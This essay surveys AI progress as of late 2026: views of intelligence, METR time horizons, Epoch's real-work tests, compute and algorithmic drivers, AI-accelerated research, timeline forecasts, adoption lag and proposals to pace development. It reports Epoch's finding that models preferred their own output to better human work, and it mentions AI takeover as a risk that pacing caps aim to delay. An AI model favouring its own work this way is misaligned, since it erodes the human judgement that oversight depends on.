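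The disagreement over vocabulary reflects a deeper one about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that researchers often hold without stating them. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that no common scale can rank them.

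Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where obstacles block the direct route and landmarks are more useful. Suppose the ant scores 1 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, while a bird scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the desert counts for 80%, the ant scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.42. If the forest counts for 80%, the bird does, 0.78 to 0.28. Realists have proposed measures of intelligence that add up performance in this way, and pluralists object that the choice of weights decides the ranking.

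How ants rank against birds depends on how we weight different environments, but if one system is better in every environment, no choice of weights can change the order. Suppose that a machine is better than people at 90 of 100 kinds of work. A pluralist about intelligence can refuse to call the machine more intelligent, and can insist that its 90 skills have nothing in common, yet still accept each of the 90 comparisons. The strictest pluralists reject even these, because they think a person and a machine solve different problems when they do what looks like the same task. But a company that needs its invoices processed can compare the invoices and replace the clerk without settling what the clerk and the machine have in common.

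Pluralism therefore gives some reason to doubt that machines will become human-like minds, but no reason to doubt that they can outperform people at most work. Doing so would not require a single versatile model. Drexler's collection of specialised services could do the same work, and it fits a pluralist view of intelligence better.

Chalmers had already anticipated critics who deny that general intelligence exists. In a second version of his argument, he replaces intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming, that helps in building systems with more of that ability. If programming ability keeps growing in this way, any ability linked to it will grow too. He thinks such a link is more plausible for scientific ability than for wisdom or happiness, and he leaves open how strong these links are.

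The disagreement between pluralists and realists is most useful where it concerns those links. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that when a model fails at long-term planning, realists tend to see a missing component that more training or better engineering will supply, while pluralists tend to see evidence that the model works fundamentally differently. If the realists are right, the gaps that people now fill should close at roughly the same time. If the pluralists are right, some gaps could stay open for decades after others close, and people working in them could keep benefiting from augmentation. Nobody can work out from a definition of intelligence which gaps will close or how quickly.

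## How likely are more capable general systems?

Recent models are better evidence of which gaps are closing than any definition is. Forecasts based on them need careful reading, because "AGI by 2030" can mean that systems will be able to do more, that people will let them work longer without supervision, or that employers will use them in place of staff. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a hospital could have a system that diagnoses better than its doctors but still require a doctor to approve every diagnosis and employ as many doctors as before.

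Whether a person can still improve the result depends on how capable the system is, so capability matters most to augmentation as a way of solving problems. Wages and the market for tools that help workers depend more on how many employers replace people, which may happen long after it becomes possible. Autonomy matters less by itself, since a system that waits for approval at every step may need nothing else from the person.

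### What systems can do in December 2026

The most striking gains are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A Claude model also found, unaided, the core of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It could not simply have assembled the answer from what it had read, because many papers had assumed the hypothesis was true.

OpenAI saw a similar jump. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company had tested models on open mathematical problems for more than a year when one upgrade began to produce groundbreaking results, one after another in a single chat thread.

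The best-known measure for software is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that the time horizon was about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. That is roughly ten doublings in under four years. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

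The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make any one horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

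Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

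Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same weakness when it gave six recent models tasks from its daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

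The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious flaw in a system that is supposed to improve itself, and it means a person is still needed to recognise the better version. But Epoch tested a handful of models on one small organisation's work, and its staff both set the standard and did the grading.

Figures from inside the laboratories show that the length of task agents can handle depends heavily on how reliable they need to be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that if agents must succeed 80% of the time, they can handle tasks of only about 16 minutes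 at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Extrapolating from benchmarks would have predicted about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the actual figure. METR had expected some gap, because a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers it uses for comparison. If task lengths doubled every four months, agents would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months, but Naam finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October. A researcher who can check a result in a minute can already delegate an afternoon's work and throw away half of it, but people can delegate far less when mistakes are hard to find.

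In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI. When told to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year, the model considered 22 ideas and built a service that uses the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers which water and park projects are getting funding. Mollick's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, which he notes leaves out most jobs.

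### What drives the gains

Spending on computing power is the most visible driver of AI progress. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Three more years of fourfold growth would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion, so this growth will have to slow unless revenue rises nearly as fast.

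Better methods have mattered more than bigger training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company could train a model each year that would have needed six times as much computing power the year before, without buying more chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to test new methods.

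Some of these methods improve pretraining. Researchers measure this stage by loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Pachocki reports that loss on OpenAI's main test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next word or part of a word rose from 37% to 47%. That seems a small change given how much more the later model can do. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss cannot fall to zero, but nobody knows how low it can go.

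Other methods improve post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
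| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with much more reinforcement learning, scored higher. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a reason to expect this driver to slow. When reinforcement learning used 1% of a laboratory's training compute, the laboratory could increase that compute fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%. From there, raising the share can at most double it, and after that it can grow only as fast as total training compute. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, which helps to explain why judgement has lagged.

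AI progress has continued even when one source of it slowed. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models got much better through reasoning. Pretraining then started improving quickly again with GPT-5.3.

### AI's part in AI research

AI's growing role in its own development could change the pace of progress more than any other driver. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying it, using internal data and about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training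 compute had not caused this, and thought the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of it. The team saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but said it might have missed one.

The acceleration is better established than its cause. Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration too.

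So far, most of AI's help with AI research has been augmentation. METR learned at Anthropic that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The study had no group in which the AI worked alone.

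METR tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, worked on it without help. The best two achieved further gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while human contestants' gains had cost roughly $2,500 in labour per 1%. The models predate Fable 5, so the result may already be out of date.

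AI laboratories now have something like the loop that Carter and Nielsen hoped for, although it uses coding agents rather than slider interfaces. Here augmentation speeds up the development of general AI, and each new model can also do more of the research without the people it used to help.

### Forecasts and what they measure

The AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, reacted most strongly to METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This would be a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even the best in the world, than do without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows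 development by much.

According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. A three-year change within a few months shows how sensitive these models are to their assumptions. Zvi himself puts the chance for 2027 below 50% but would be surprised not to see something close to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028. In April, Kokotajlo, another member of the group, had moved his forecast for automated coding more than a year earlier, partly because he was impressed by Opus 4.6 and reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that any particular time horizon corresponds to automated coding, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers (2026, *Q2.5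 2026 Timelines Update*).

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast in November, largely because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Pachocki also draws a comparison with mathematics, and thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Testing an idea for training a model takes chips and time, whereas Lean can check a proof at once.

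Ege Erdil of Mechanize gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2040 exists because the dates refer to different milestones, and automating AI research is a much smaller achievement than automating everything people do. The rest comes from disagreement about whether the first would quickly lead to the second.

Systems much more capable than today's seem very likely by 2030 unless development is deliberately halted, since several drivers of progress would have to stall at about the same time to prevent them. It is much less certain that these systems will match good researchers at choosing problems and recognising important results. METR and Epoch both found AI lagging in this ability, and the forecasts of short timelines depend on it catching up.

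### From capability to replacement

A forecast that is right about capability may still be wrong about jobs. Narayanan argues in his keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He describes four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and organisations change their structure, training and rules. A laboratory milestone completes only part of the first stage. In software, models needed coding agents before they were very useful, and programmers then had to learn that casual prompting was a poor way to build serious software. Narayanan thinks the fourth stage, the slowest, has not really started even in software.

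Narayanan adds that AI companies cannot complete that stage for their customers, just as electric utilities could not redesign factories. His argument is strongest for existing organisations, which have staff, contracts and legal duties. A new company can avoid reorganising by never hiring the staff, and if it wins customers quickly, slow change at older firms will not protect their employees. His argument also leaves out a sudden break, which the AI Futures Project predicts.

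Acemoglu expects a slow effect for similar reasons. In the essay that Huxiu translated, he explains his 2024 estimate that AI would take over no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He judged that AI could automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that companies would automate about a quarter of those. Even if better models could now do 40% of the work, automating a quarter of it would bring the total to only 10%. Fast adoption would therefore undermine his estimate more than better models would.

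His example is speech recognition, which he has relied on since an injury in 1997. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already about 95% accurate that year. Its maker was then acquired by a company that went bankrupt within months, later owners concentrated on medical and business customers, and ordinary users saw little improvement for two decades. Use can lag behind capability for a long time, though speech recognition never attracted nearly as much investment as AI agents do now.

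Slow adoption gives people time to learn new skills and governments time to act, but it does not preserve the contribution of people who already work with the strongest systems. A programmer at Anthropic may stop adding anything to what these systems can do alone years before an accountant in a small town does. She will then have to decide whether augmentation was worth having for its own sake.

### Slowing down on purpose

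In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on loss. As the table above shows, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, external auditors in laboratories, and a wait before a company uses its newest model to develop the next one.

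Limits on the size of a training run have a similar weakness. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish's warning that rules covering only runs above 10²⁶ operations would miss some very capable models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, in about 15 months a run of that size will produce models as capable as a 10²⁶ run produces today, so any fixed threshold would need regular revision.

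*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking their figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In one of their illustrations, the share spent on making AI more capable falls from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would then get far more use out of existing models, and people would be needed for longer to do what AI can't. This would probably help augmentation, although customers could also use the extra capacity to automate whatever current agents do well.

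A year is short compared with the decades Yudkowsky's plan to enhance human intelligence might take. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year will most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. Like other voluntary limits, a cap would also favour any laboratory that refused it.
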